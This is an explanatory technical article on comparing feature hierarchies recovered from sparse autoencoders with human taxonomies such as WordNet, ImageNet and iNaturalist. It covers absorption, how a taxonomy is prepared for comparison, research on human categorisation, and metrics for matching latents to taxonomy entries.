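# Validating sparse-dictionary feature hierarchies against WordNet and other human taxonomies

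## Sparse dictionaries, feature trees and human taxonomies

A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into long lists of numbers. To learn what those numbers represent, researchers often use a sparse dictionary, a method that rewrites each list as a sum of a few parts chosen from thousands. Many of the parts correspond to things people can name, such as dogs, divorce or words that begin with S. Some methods also order the parts from general to specific, with "dog" below "animal". To judge such an ordering, researchers commonly compare it with one made by people. They usually choose WordNet, a database of English word meanings, or the class tree of the image collection ImageNet, which derives from WordNet. Biological classification can also be used.

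### Activations and latents

The numbers that a network computes partway through its work on an input are its activations. At any one layer they form a vector *x*, typically with a few thousand entries, and a single entry rarely has a clear meaning of its own. Sparse dictionaries rest on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. On this view, which Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, set out formally, an activation vector is a weighted sum:

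$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M$$

Each $a_i$ is the direction for one concept, and $z_i$ is how strongly that concept is present in the input. There are far more concepts (*M*) than entries in *x*, so many different sets of weights $z_i$ could add up to the same vector. The dictionary has to be sparse because, under suitable conditions, this ambiguity disappears if only a few weights are above zero on any one input.

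A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for such a decomposition. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, write as

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The encoder computes a list of strengths *f*, and the function σ keeps them from going below zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by a fixed direction, one column of $W_{dec}$, and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of the original vector *x*. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder, without using concept labels, so that $\hat{x}$ is close to *x* while few strengths are above zero. To limit the number of strengths above zero, some versions penalize the total strength, and others keep only the *k* largest strengths.

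Each learned unit of the dictionary is called a latent. A latent has a fixed direction and a strength that varies by input, and it fires on an input when its strength is above zero. Latents are learned without labels. A person or a language model labels each one after looking at the inputs on which it fires most strongly, so "the bird latent" means a latent whose strongest inputs looked like birds to whoever labeled it.

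Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents. Size affects how general the latents are. A small dictionary may have one latent for mathematics where a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry, which is called feature splitting.

### Hierarchies of latents

An ordinary sparse autoencoder yields a flat list of features, with nothing to connect "corgi" to "dog". Most of this work defines a hierarchy by when features are present. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines one feature as the parent of another if it fires every time the other does. A recovered hierarchy is any tree or graph of parent and child latents that researchers extract from a dictionary, which they do in two ways.

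An imposed hierarchy is part of the dictionary's architecture or training loss. Bussmann and colleagues train nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which must reconstruct the input by itself. This pushes the first few latents, which all the dictionaries share, towards general concepts. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) instead attach a small dictionary to each general latent and run it only when that latent fires, so "corgi" cannot fire without "dog". This design constrains when the two latents fire but does not determine what they mean.

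An inferred hierarchy is built after training, usually by analysing which latents fire together. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) ran their dictionaries on 500,000 images and drew a link from one latent to another when the first fired on a large enough share of the inputs that activated the second. They then deleted links that a longer path already implied. They had to infer links even for most dictionaries with hierarchical training, because nested training encourages a general-to-specific order but doesn't assign each latent a parent.

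Firing together is weak evidence that two latents are parent and child, though, because a latent that fires on nearly every input would count as the parent of almost any other. In *Tree SAE*, Cao (2026) found that this criterion often pairs latents with unrelated concepts, and added a second condition on how parent and child contribute to the reconstruction.

The opposite error, a missing link between latents that belong together, has a well-understood cause called absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on inputs that a more specific latent already accounts for. Chanin and colleagues found a clear case in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One latent fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A latent specific to "short" fires instead, and it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction as the general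 latent would have.

The pressure towards sparsity explains why. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction *p* and the word "short" by a direction *c*, where *p* and *c* are perpendicular unit vectors. On the word "short", the activation vector then contains *p* + *c*. A dictionary with one latent for *p* and one for *c* reconstructs this sum by firing both, at a total strength of 2. If the second latent points along *p* + *c* instead, it can reconstruct the sum at a strength of √2, or about 1.4, without the first latent firing. The reconstruction is equally good and the sparsity penalty is lower. Chanin and colleagues found the same effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific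 one was present.

Absorption makes it harder to infer a hierarchy from which features fire together. It can reduce the number of active features precisely where the child never occurs without its parent, so genuine parent-child pairs are most at risk of losing their link. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, several hundred in all, and doubted that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity would fix it.

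Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about larger dictionaries. Their theory predicts that a general latent which disappears as dictionaries grow should return in still larger ones, provided the sparsity is right. They tested this on two text-embedding models with three hierarchies (prefixes, geography and species), and recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest dictionary sizes. The general latents could still have some gaps at the size where recovery is best, so the two sets of findings may conflict less than they seem to.

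### WordNet, ImageNet and a small example

WordNet's basic unit is the synset, a set of words that share one sense. Miller's *WordNet* (1995) reports that the database contained more than 118,000 word forms and more than 90,000 senses. A word with several senses belongs to several synsets. *Sample usage for wordnet*, which documents NLTK's Python interface to the database, lists eight synsets for "dog", including the animal, the sausage, the scoundrel and the verb meaning to chase.

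WordNet links noun synsets by "is a kind of" relations. The more general synset in a pair is the hypernym and the more specific one is the hyponym. Maple is a hypernym of sugar maple, and tree is a hypernym of maple, so a sugar maple is also a tree. Miller observed that a noun usually has only one hypernym, so the hierarchy is roughly a tree, though some synsets have more than one parent. The animal sense of "dog" has two, canine and domestic animal, and fourteen synsets lie above it, up to the root, "entity". The lowest common ancestor of two synsets is the most specific synset that contains both. For dog and cat, it is carnivore.

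A recovered hierarchy that allows each latent only one parent therefore cannot reproduce WordNet exactly, however good the dictionary is. According to *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026), most dictionaries that learn parent-child links during training have had this restriction. The paper introduces one that lets a child have several parents. Grandien and colleagues also allow several parents in the graphs they infer.

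ImageNet supplies photographs for WordNet synsets. By August 2014 it held about 14 million images across 21,841 synsets, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Most research uses a subset of 1,000 classes from the annual recognition challenge. The organisers chose these so that no class is an ancestor of another, making the classes the leaves of a trimmed tree in which every higher node is a group of classes. These groups give each image a set of more general labels without further annotation. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), for instance, looks up the synset of each class, collects all its ancestors, and labels the images with whichever of 55 broad concepts, such as plant, tool and vehicle, appear among them. The labels inherit WordNet's peculiarities, including that it is a hierarchy of word meanings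 rather than of objects, as *BREEDS* (2020) points out.

A taxonomy of seven entries is enough to show how a comparison works:

```
animal
├── bird
│   ├── owl
│   └── hawk
└── fish
    ├── trout
    └── shark
```

This reference taxonomy, the human-made hierarchy used to check the recovered one, is much simpler than real taxonomies. For example, ConceptNet, a public knowledge graph that incorporates WordNet, places trout under both food fish and salmonid, and puts elasmobranch and cartilaginous fish between shark and fish.

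Ideally, a dictionary would have seven latents, one for each entry, with the same six links between them. Only the owl, bird and animal latents would fire on a photograph of an owl. If the owl latent had absorbed "bird", the bird latent would fire on hawks but not on owls, and a method that infers links from firing would not identify the bird latent as the owl latent's parent.

### Four claims behind a match

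Suppose that somebody trains a dictionary, recovers a hierarchy and finds that it agrees well with this tree. They might take the agreement as support for any of four claims:

1. A simple classifier could read the taxonomy off the model's activations.
2. The dictionary's latents have the same arrangement as the taxonomy.
3. The statistics of the training data have the taxonomy's shape.
4. The model's computation uses the taxonomy.

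These can come apart, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

Researchers don't need a dictionary to test whether the taxonomy can be read from the activations. The standard tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations with known labels, here perhaps one probe for "bird" and another for "owl". Chanin and colleagues compared probes with latents at recognising a word's first letter, and in every Gemma dictionary they examined, the best-matching latents did worse than the probes. The latents had captured only imperfectly the information in the activations. So a dictionary with a badly arranged set of bird latents would be poor evidence that the model cannot tell birds from fish. A latent that fires on all birds and nothing else would be stronger evidence that the model can distinguish birds, because the encoder computes every latent's strength from the activations.

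The claim about training data is harder to separate from the claim about latents, because a dictionary reflects a model, and the training data shaped that model. Grandien and colleagues give an example from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with their captions. In one of their hierarchies, a latent for "pool" has swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables beneath it. These look quite different, and the researchers attribute the grouping to the word that the captions share. Owls and hawks could likewise end up under one latent because people write about them in similar terms. An agreement score can't show whether a grouping comes from captions, appearance or biology. Finding out would require examining the captions or comparing models with different training data.

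The inputs on which researchers train the dictionary also matter. Peng and colleagues kept the model fixed and trained dictionaries on five different datasets. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched across pairs of dictionaries, far more than with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding directions in data. But a large part of the dictionary, and so of any hierarchy built from it, still depends on the choice of inputs.

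Latents could match the taxonomy perfectly even if the model doesn't use it, so showing that it does requires an intervention. In an ablation, researchers set a latent's strength to zero and measure the effect on the model's output. Chanin and colleagues did this for the latent specific to "short" while the model was naming the word's first letter, and the model's preference for the correct letter fell sharply. The ablation had no significant effect when they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent, so that direction was responsible for the drop. A comparable test for the animal tree might suppress the "bird" direction while the model processes text about an owl, and check whether the model becomes less likely to predict that the owl has feathers.

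A comparison with WordNet measures how similar a hierarchy of latents is to a hierarchy of synsets, and involves none of these steps. It therefore directly tests only the claim that the latents are arranged like the taxonomy. Even for that claim, what the result shows depends on which taxonomy one chooses, how one pairs latents with its entries, and what score an arbitrary arrangement would have got.

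## Choosing and preparing the reference taxonomy

A link between two entries means different things in different taxonomies. WordNet's noun links relate word senses, while a species tree records which organisms biologists group together. A recovered feature hierarchy could match one well and the other badly without either result being wrong.

| Reference taxonomy | What a link from child to parent means | What it leaves out |
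|---|---|---|
| WordNet nouns | An owl is a kind of bird | Code, syntax, discourse, most named people and places |
| WordNet verbs | To whisper is to talk in a particular way | The same, plus whoever or whatever takes part in the action |
| ImageNet's 1,000 classes | A photograph of an owl is also a photograph of a bird | Anything abstract or hard to photograph |
| iNaturalist species tree | A species belongs to a genus, a genus to a family, and so on | Everything except living things |
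| ConceptNet | Varies: "is a", "part of", "used for" and others | A single root and, for most entries, a fixed word sense |
| Domain ontologies, such as those of biomedicine | Whatever the field has defined | Everything outside the field |

WordNet's noun hierarchy is the usual choice, largely because of its size. Georgiev and Georgiev (2025), in *Dynamic semantic networks for exploration of creative thinking*, count 82,192 noun meanings and 158,441 words in version 3.1. They also report that WordNet contains over 99.8% of the nouns in a set of recorded design conversations, so ordinary nouns are rarely missing.

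Much of what a language model handles is not a noun, however. Latents can respond to a closing bracket in computer code, a subordinate clause or the start of a quotation, and none of these has a WordNet entry. The "starts with S" latent described earlier has no entry either, so a comparison with WordNet would not count a "starts with SH" latent as correctly placed below it. (A taxonomy of prefixes, like the one Peng and colleagues used, avoids the problem for prefix latents.) Researchers therefore have to decide which latents to compare before scoring them. Otherwise, a low score may only reflect the share of latents that respond to something other than nouns.

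Adding verbs has limited benefit because WordNet stores each part of speech in its own network, with few links between them. The verb "hunt" and the noun "hunter" therefore have no common ancestor, even though a latent for hunting might well fire on both.

Each ImageNet photograph is labelled with its class, which removes any doubt about word senses. But more than a hundred of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so an average over classes gives dogs over a tenth of the weight. iNaturalist is a website where volunteers post labelled photographs of wild plants and animals. Its species tree is more regular because every species has a place at the same main ranks from kingdom down, so it is better for testing whether latents are ordered by generality. However, biologists group species by descent, which may not be visible in a photograph or mentioned in a caption.

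### What "is a" means

The words "is a" cover several relations. Brachman's *What is-a is and isn't* (1983) catalogued how designers of semantic networks (diagrams of concepts joined by labelled links) had interpreted the phrase, and recommended splitting it into simpler components. "A canary is a bird" can mean that the set of canaries lies inside the set of birds, or that a typical canary has the properties of a typical bird. "Tweety is a canary" instead places an individual in a class. Ontogenesis (2010), an online collection of articles on biomedical ontologies, warns that people also confuse "is a" with "part of" and "member of", and notes that biomedical ontologies adopted a shared explicit definition for this reason.

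The usual test for a parent latent is whether it fires whenever its child does. This test assumes that every member of the child category also belongs to the parent category, but WordNet's links do not always support that assumption.

Early versions of WordNet used the same link for "a heroine is a woman" and "Rosa Parks is a woman". *WordNet Nouns* (Miller and Hristea, 2006) recounts that ontologists including Gangemi and Oltramari complained that this confused individuals with concepts. Miller, who created WordNet, and Hristea then went through 24,073 synsets by hand and tagged 7,671 of them as instances. Among the hard cases, they counted Beethoven the composer as an instance, but "Beethoven" in the sense of his music as a class. Hristea considered the Bible an instance, like any other sacred text, but they settled on Miller's view that it was a class because WordNet listed several versions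 beneath it.

Since WordNet 2.1, researchers have been able to drop instances or treat them separately. This choice matters because a dictionary trained on a language model may well have latents for particular cities or people. It is sensible for a "Berlin" latent to sit below a "city" latent, but Berlin is an instance of a city, not a type of city in the way that an owl is a type of bird.

The taxonomy also mixes types with roles, and the tags don't distinguish them. OntoClean, Guarino and Welty's method for checking taxonomies, relies partly on asking whether something could stop belonging to a category and still exist. "Person" is a type because a person cannot stop being one and still exist, while "student" is a role because a student can. A role should therefore never sit above a type, since something could then leave the general category while remaining in the specific one.

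Ontologists who applied the method to the upper levels of WordNet 1.6 found several such links. For example, "person" had two parents, "organism" and "causal agent", and they proposed dropping the link to "causal agent". They also found "chordate" and "larva" directly below "animal", alongside "work animal", "domestic animal", "captive" and "prey". "Dog" has two parents in WordNet because of the same mixture. "Canine" is a type, whereas "domestic animal" is a role that a feral dog doesn't fill.

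Suppose a dictionary has a latent for prey that fires on text about trout being eaten. The latent is accurate, but WordNet does not list trout under "prey", so a comparison would count each of those firings as a mistake. Roles such as prey fit poorly in a tree of kinds because the same role can apply to members of many kinds.

Whether these are defects depends on the purpose. Miller and Hristea point out that WordNet began as a description of lexical knowledge rather than an ontology, and English speakers do say that a dog is a domestic animal. If the aim is to test whether latents follow the way people use words, the mixture of roles and types may be part of what the model ought to have learned. The mixture is a problem mainly for the stronger claim that latents follow the kinds of things that exist.

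### Depth, senses and topics

The number of links between two synsets is a poor guide to how different they are in generality. "Dog" is seven links below "animal" by way of "canine", on a path that includes synsets such as "carnivore", "mammal" and "vertebrate", but only two links below it by way of "domestic animal". "Prey" and "chordate" are both one link below "animal", though they are not equally general. WordNet's compilers divided zoology very finely, and a synset's depth mostly reflects how finely they divided its branch.

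Multiple parents also make distance ambiguous. Georgiev and Georgiev give the example of "workspace" and "yellow", whose lowest common ancestor is the root, "entity". The route through the root has 14 links, but another route has only 12 because it goes down from one parent to a shared child and up to another parent. Researchers who compare distances between latents with distances in WordNet need to state which distance they use.

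The word "horse" belongs to five noun synsets: the animal, the gymnastics apparatus, the chess knight, the sawhorse and the cavalry. If researchers test a latent on the word alone, they cannot tell which synset it should match. A latent that fires on "horse" in sentences about carpentry could be a good latent for tools or a bad one for animals.

WordNet also places words that belong to one topic far apart, since it sorts them by kind. Tennis is an activity, a tennis racket is an artifact and a tennis player is a person. The lowest common ancestor of tennis and either of the other two is "entity", as it would be for tennis and a volcano. A latent that fires on all three, with more specific latents for rackets and players beneath it, would be easy for a person to label and useful for predicting the next word, but judged against WordNet it would appear to group unrelated concepts.

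### Preparing WordNet for a comparison

Researchers select part of WordNet before comparing it with latents, and their selections can differ greatly. Two projects both started from WordNet and the vocabulary of Google's Gemma models, but *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) kept 11,735 noun synsets, while *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) kept 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets. Both compared WordNet with the vectors that a model assigns to words and didn't use a sparse dictionary, but anyone comparing it with latents has to make the same choices.

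**Fixing word senses.** Nava and Wyart wanted one word to stand for each synset. They began with single-word nouns that occur in WordNet, in a large sample of Wikipedia and as a single unit in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 17,566. They then scored how far each word ℓ belongs to a synset *s*:

$$\text{monosemy}(\ell, s) = \frac{\text{count}(\ell, s)}{\sum_{s'} \text{count}(\ell, s')}$$

WordNet provides counts of how often a word is used in each of its senses. If "horse" had a count of 9 for the animal and 1 for all its other senses combined, its score for the animal would be 9/10, or 0.9. The word with the highest score was chosen for each synset, with ties going to the more frequent word. Synsets for which no word ranked first were removed.

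This filter yields a clean list, but it only chooses a label. The vector for "horse" still reflects every sense in which people use the word. The filter also changes the sample, because common words tend to have the most senses and are more likely to drop out or lose some of their synsets. For latents, a better option is to measure firing on photographs or on whole sentences annotated with the intended sense. This takes more work, and rare senses will have few examples.

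**Turning the graph into a tree.** Many methods need each entry to have only one parent. By Georgiev and Georgiev's count, WordNet 3.1 has 84,505 links among its 82,192 noun meanings (synsets), whereas a tree of that size would have 82,191. With 2,314 extra links, under 3% of synsets can have more than one parent. More synsets than that are affected, because everything below such a synset inherits both lines of ancestry. For example, "dog" is under both "canine" and "domestic animal", so every breed of dog is too.

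Nava and Wyart kept whichever parent lies deepest below the root and broke ties alphabetically. For "dog", this rule keeps "canine" and drops "domestic animal". For "person", it keeps "organism" and drops "causal agent", as the ontologists had recommended. In both cases the rule keeps a type and drops a role, but only because WordNet's compilers put more layers into biology than into roles. It may not do so elsewhere, and the alphabetical tie-break is arbitrary.

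When the rule removes a link, it also removes some ancestor pairs. If it removes the link between "dog" and "domestic animal", a dictionary that places its dog latent below a domestic-animal latent will score lower for an arrangement that is in WordNet. Researchers could instead copy an entry under each of its parents, but then one latent has to match two entries. They could also keep the graph and use a score that allows several parents, which seems better when the recovered hierarchy is itself a graph, like those of Grandien and colleagues.

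When a synset is removed, its children need new parents. Nava and Wyart attach each remaining synset to its nearest remaining ancestor. For example, their rules exclude "living thing" because all its names in WordNet have two words, so "organism" is attached to the nearest remaining synset above it.

If "bird" is missing from the seven-entry animal tree in the previous section, "owl" and "hawk" become children of "animal", level with "fish". A dictionary that groups owls with hawks then gets no credit for it, and a test of how well it separates siblings will compare owls with all fish. Contraction also shortens some routes and not others. Nava and Wyart checked one consequence by measuring how the tendency of two words to appear near each other falls off with distance. The curve had much the same shape in the contracted tree as in the original graph, so their choices probably did little harm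 for that purpose, though an average over thousands of pairs could hide large changes in particular branches.

For their main tests, they went further and sampled small balanced trees, each with 15 words on four levels and two children per parent. Their theory's predictions are clearest for trees of this shape. WordNet as a whole has a very different shape, which limits how far the results carry over to a hierarchy with uneven branches.

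Park and colleagues estimated a direction for each concept from the vectors of its member words, so they needed many words for each synset. They collected the words in a synset and in all the synsets below it, added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. Since "owl", "owls", "Owl" and "Owls" count separately, 50 words could come from as few as 13 nouns.

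The threshold makes the estimates more reliable but removes detail. Fewer than 1% of WordNet's noun synsets meet it, and most of those are general, because a synset needs many words beneath it to pass. Narrow concepts such as "owl" are unlikely to qualify. A comparison on the remaining synsets can show whether a model separates mammals from reptiles, but it can hardly test the lower branches, where many of a large dictionary's latents are likely to belong.

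Pooling words from lower levels of the taxonomy, if done literally, puts "horse" in the lists for both animals and artifacts. It also makes every child's word list a subset of its parent's. This overlap can produce apparent structure by itself, so it needs a control.

Researchers could defend several combinations of these choices, so they have reason to settle them before seeing any scores, publish the list of surviving entries, and rerun the comparison with at least one choice changed. The rerun helps check whether the result depends on an arbitrary choice, such as breaking ties alphabetically, rather than on the model.

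### How people classify

Even a carefully prepared taxonomic tree idealises how people classify things. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s and found several ways in which people depart from a single nested tree.

Rosch, Mervis and colleagues proposed in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976) that people make their most important distinctions at one level of a taxonomy. In four experiments on common English nouns for concrete objects, they identified the basic categories at this level as the most inclusive ones whose members still have a lot in common. Basic categories carry the most information and differ most from each other. For living things, this level seems to be around "bird" or "tree" for people in industrialised societies. Going up from "bird" to "animal" loses most of the shared features, and going down to "owl" adds comparatively few.

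A dictionary with excellent latents for birds and trees but poor ones for vertebrates might resemble human concepts more closely than one that is equally good at every level. A score that weights every WordNet level equally would rank the second dictionary higher.

People's categories also do not always nest. In *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, Hampton (1982) looked for cases in which people accept that an X is a Y and that a Y is a Z, but deny that an X is a Z. Twenty students rated 80 objects, first as members of one of five groups, such as chairs, beds or lamps, and then as furniture. Among the groups a student had accepted as furniture, 22% of the judgements showed this pattern. For example, all 20 students counted chairs as furniture, but ten said that a car seat is a chair and is not furniture. In a second experiment, with 22 students and eight general categories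 including sports, tools and pets, the rate was 21.2%. The rate varied from 2% for one group of tools to 44% for knives as kitchen utensils.

These percentages do not show how common such cases are in everyday thought, because Hampton chose objects likely to produce them, aiming for about a quarter. But the students gave these answers consistently to the same objects, and those in the second experiment did not change their minds about the general statements after going through the counterexamples.

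Ambiguity is an alternative explanation, since a car headlight may be a "lamp" in a different sense from a desk lamp. Hampton reasoned that, if so, the students who did not break the chain should exclude the object from both categories. For the 44 objects that divided opinion most, 230 of these students' answers excluded the object from both categories, but 232 included it in both. Ambiguity could therefore account for about half of the objects at most. Hampton concluded that people hear "a chair is a kind of furniture" as typically true rather than true of every chair, which is the second of the two readings of "a canary is a bird".

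This makes absorption harder to diagnose. If the chair latent fires on car seats but the furniture latent doesn't, the dictionary could be at fault, or it could accurately reflect a category that half of Hampton's students would recognise.

People classify borderline cases inconsistently. In McCloskey and Glucksberg's *Natural categories* (1978), thirty students judged 540 pairs of items and categories in two separate sessions. They agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. On intermediate items, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often reversed their own earlier answers. We therefore can't expect even a person to agree fully with a taxonomy that has an entry for everything.

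People also classify the same things in several ways at once, which is called cross-classification. A bagel, for example, is both a bread and a breakfast food (Murphy and Ross, 1999, *Induction with cross-classified categories*). *Food for thought* (Ross and Murphy, 1999) examined cross-classification in seven studies of food. Participants grouped foods by kind, such as vegetables and meats, and by the situation in which people eat them, such as breakfast foods and snacks. When they sorted foods into piles, they relied mostly on kind, though situation had some influence. Tests of similarity and reaction speed showed that situations came to mind less readily than kinds, but more readily than categories invented for the experiment. Both types of category supported inferences, but about different things, such as a food's nutrients if it is a meat, or what people will drink with it if it is a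 dinner food.

WordNet's "is a kind of" links favour grouping concepts by kind over grouping them by topic. Learning both groupings can help a language model predict text, since a text about breakfast is likely to mention bagels and eggs together.

Even in biology, which has a scientific taxonomy, the trees people produce match it only partly. Researchers have asked lowland Maya and various groups in the United States, including the Native American Menominee, to sort local animals and plants into piles, and then used a clustering method to turn the piles into trees. The correlation between these trees and scientific classification averaged 0.75 at the level of everyday kinds such as oak or robin, but fell to about 0.5 when higher levels were included. Many of the differences follow appearance. The Itza' Maya, for instance, group bats with birds. So a recovered hierarchy that matched the scientific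 tree only moderately well, and mostly at the lower levels, would resemble human trees in that respect.

### Using references that disagree

Library and information scientists have long disputed whether one classification could serve every purpose. Gnoli (2025), in *Is an all-purpose classification possible?*, describes an influential school that thinks it could not, because every classification reflects a perspective and a purpose. For example, botanists classify both rice and bamboo as grasses, while a cook would group only rice with wheat. Even if this school is wrong in general, agreement with one taxonomy does not rule out that another would have fitted better.

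The remedy is to use at least two references that group some of the items differently. WordNet, ImageNet and ConceptNet are poor choices to pair with each other because they share an origin. Better pairs are taxonomies of foods by kind and by meal, or of animals by descent and by appearance.

The informative items are those on which the two references conflict. A bagel, for example, belongs with a baguette if foods are grouped by kind, but with porridge if they are grouped by meal. A recovered hierarchy that allows only one parent per latent cannot match both groupings, so scoring these items separately shows which one it follows. A hierarchy that allows several parents may recover both, and a comparison with WordNet alone would then count the meal grouping as an error.

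## Matching dictionary latents to taxonomy entries

Sparse dictionaries are trained without labels, so researchers have to decide which taxonomy entry, if any, each latent stands for. They mostly base this decision on the set of classes on which the latent fires, the examples that activate it most strongly, its precision and recall for each entry, or a language model's description of it. Different methods can assign the same latent to different entries, and every later score depends on the assignment.

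### The set of classes

One simple method is to list the classes on which a latent fires and look up their lowest common ancestor. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared latents with ImageNet's class tree in this way. Let *C* be the set of classes on which a latent fires, *h* their lowest common ancestor (the paper's term is "lowest common hypernym") and *L*(*h*) the set of all classes under *h*. The paper defines two measures:

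$$\text{coverage}(C) = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|}, \qquad \text{height}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{\omega \in C} \text{dist}(\omega, h)$$

Coverage is the share of the classes under *h* on which the latent fires. Height is the average number of links from those classes up to *h*, so a greater height suggests a more general concept.

In the seven-entry animal tree, a latent that fires on owls and hawks matches "bird", with coverage 1 and height 1. A latent that fires on hawks and sharks matches "animal", because that is the lowest entry containing both. It fires on two of the four classes under "animal", so its coverage is 0.5, and its height is 2. The latent may respond to something specific, such as animals that attack, but the tree has no entry for that. A latent that fires on any other pair of one bird and one fish would match the same entry with the same coverage.

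The lowest common ancestor has to contain every class in *C*, so one stray class can move the match far up the tree. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include 59 birds. If a latent fires on all 59 and also on airliners, its lowest common ancestor covers most of ImageNet, and its coverage falls from 1 to about 0.06. Olson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and also note that a latent firing on only one class automatically has coverage 1, because the class is its own lowest common ancestor. A dictionary could therefore have high average coverage even if none of its latents were general.

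They used DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels or captions. For each of its 40 layers, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 latents on the vector that summarises the whole image. They also trained a linear classifier at each layer to see how much class information the vector contained. In the early layers, the vector contained almost none and few latents fired, so they report coverage only for layers 24, 28, 32 and 36.

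At layer 24, most latents fired either on a single class or on many dissimilar ones. One exception fired on seven classes, all of them birds, yet its coverage was only 0.119 (7 out of 59). At layer 36, coverage was 1.0 for 90 of the latents that fired on more than one class. These included latents for sharks and rays, whales, woodwind instruments and warships.

Those 90 latents are under 1% of the dictionary, and some of the matches are easier to achieve than they sound. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include only two whales, the grey whale and the killer whale, so a latent that fires on just those two counts as a perfect whale latent. The paper gives no chance baseline, but we can estimate a rough bound. A tree with 1,000 classes can contain at most 500 non-overlapping pairs, out of 499,500 possible. If each of the 12,288 latents fired on two classes at random, we would expect at most about 12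 to get a coverage of 1. Random firing is therefore unlikely to explain all 90. Visual similarity is a more serious alternative explanation, since a latent for large dark shapes in water might fire on both whales.

The paper's results and discussion conflict on which layers match the taxonomy best. In the results, more latents have high coverage in later layers, but according to the discussion, early layers align more strongly. The results are more credible because the paper's own classifiers detected hardly any class information in the early layers.

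### The strongest examples

Another approach considers only the inputs that activate a latent most strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al., 2025) uses it to compare a nested dictionary with iNaturalist's species tree. The dictionary's nested groups have 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 latents, sizes copied from the tree to correspond to its kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. This gives the dictionary roughly the tree's proportions, but the sizes contain no information about which species belong together.

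For each latent, they took the 16 photographs that activated it most strongly, found the lowest common ancestor of every pair, and averaged the ancestors' depths. An average of 2, for instance, would suggest that the latent represents a phylum. If each group of latents had learned the taxonomic rank that determined its size, the averages would have risen from 1 to 5 across the groups.

| Latents added by the group | Corresponding rank | Depth of that rank | Average ancestor depth |
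|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Kingdom | 1 | 3.33 |
| 13 | Phylum | 2 | 2.92 |
| 53 | Class | 3 | 3.85 |
| 290 | Order | 4 | 3.86 |
| 1,177 | Family | 5 | 4.06 |

Pach and colleagues point out that depth correlates with level and suggest that the dictionary's hierarchy can align with the human one. The averages rise overall, but they fall between the first two groups and hardly change between the third and fourth. They span little more than one rank, whereas a full match would span four. The first average deserves little weight because it comes from only three latents, and none of the averages has a chance baseline.

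The method may account for part of the mismatch, because a latent's strongest examples can come from a small part of the range of inputs it fires on. If a bird latent fires on every bird but most strongly on hawks, its top 16 photographs may all show hawks, and the method will match it to hawks. A latent for all animals could likewise appear to be a latent for one order of insects.

Averaging over pairs can also make a mixture look like a category. Suppose eight of a latent's top 16 photographs show one species of owl and the other eight show one species of oak. Of the 120 pairs, 56 show the same species (depth 7) and 64 share only the root (depth 0). The average depth is about 3.3, almost the same as for the first group in the table, although no taxon contains only owls and oaks.

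One safeguard is to pair a measure based on a latent's strongest examples with one that uses all the examples. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calculates the share of a latent's top 16 image patches that have the same label. It also ranks all the patches and calculates average precision, which is high only if most patches with the label come near the top. A bird latent whose top 16 patches all showed hawks would look like a perfect hawk latent on the first measure, but every owl patch ranked above a hawk patch would lower its average precision.

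### Precision and recall

Researchers can also treat a latent as a detector for each entry in turn and keep the entry that it detects best. Precision is the share of the inputs activating the latent that belong to the entry, and recall is the share of the entry's members that activate it. The usual summary is the F1 score, which is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

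Stray classes affect this score less than they affect the lowest common ancestor. If every class has the same number of photographs, the latent that fires on all 59 bird classes and on airliners has a recall of 1 and a precision of 59/60 for "bird". Its F1 score is 0.99, so it is still matched to "bird".

Other matches remain ambiguous because several entries get the same score. With 100 photographs of each animal, the latent that fires on hawks and sharks has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 for "animal", and a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 for both "hawk" and "shark". All three entries have an F1 score of 0.67, so the software's tie-breaking rule determines whether the latent is matched to a very general concept or a very specific one. The score also depends on the mix of examples. In ImageNet, for instance, recall for "animal" depends heavily on whether the latent fires on dogs,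 because the dataset includes so many dog breeds.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) applies the F1 score to artificial data with 16,384 known features. The true features of a real network are unknown, so researchers rely on human labels. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matches latents to 312 labelled attributes of birds, such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill, and to 80 kinds of everyday object.

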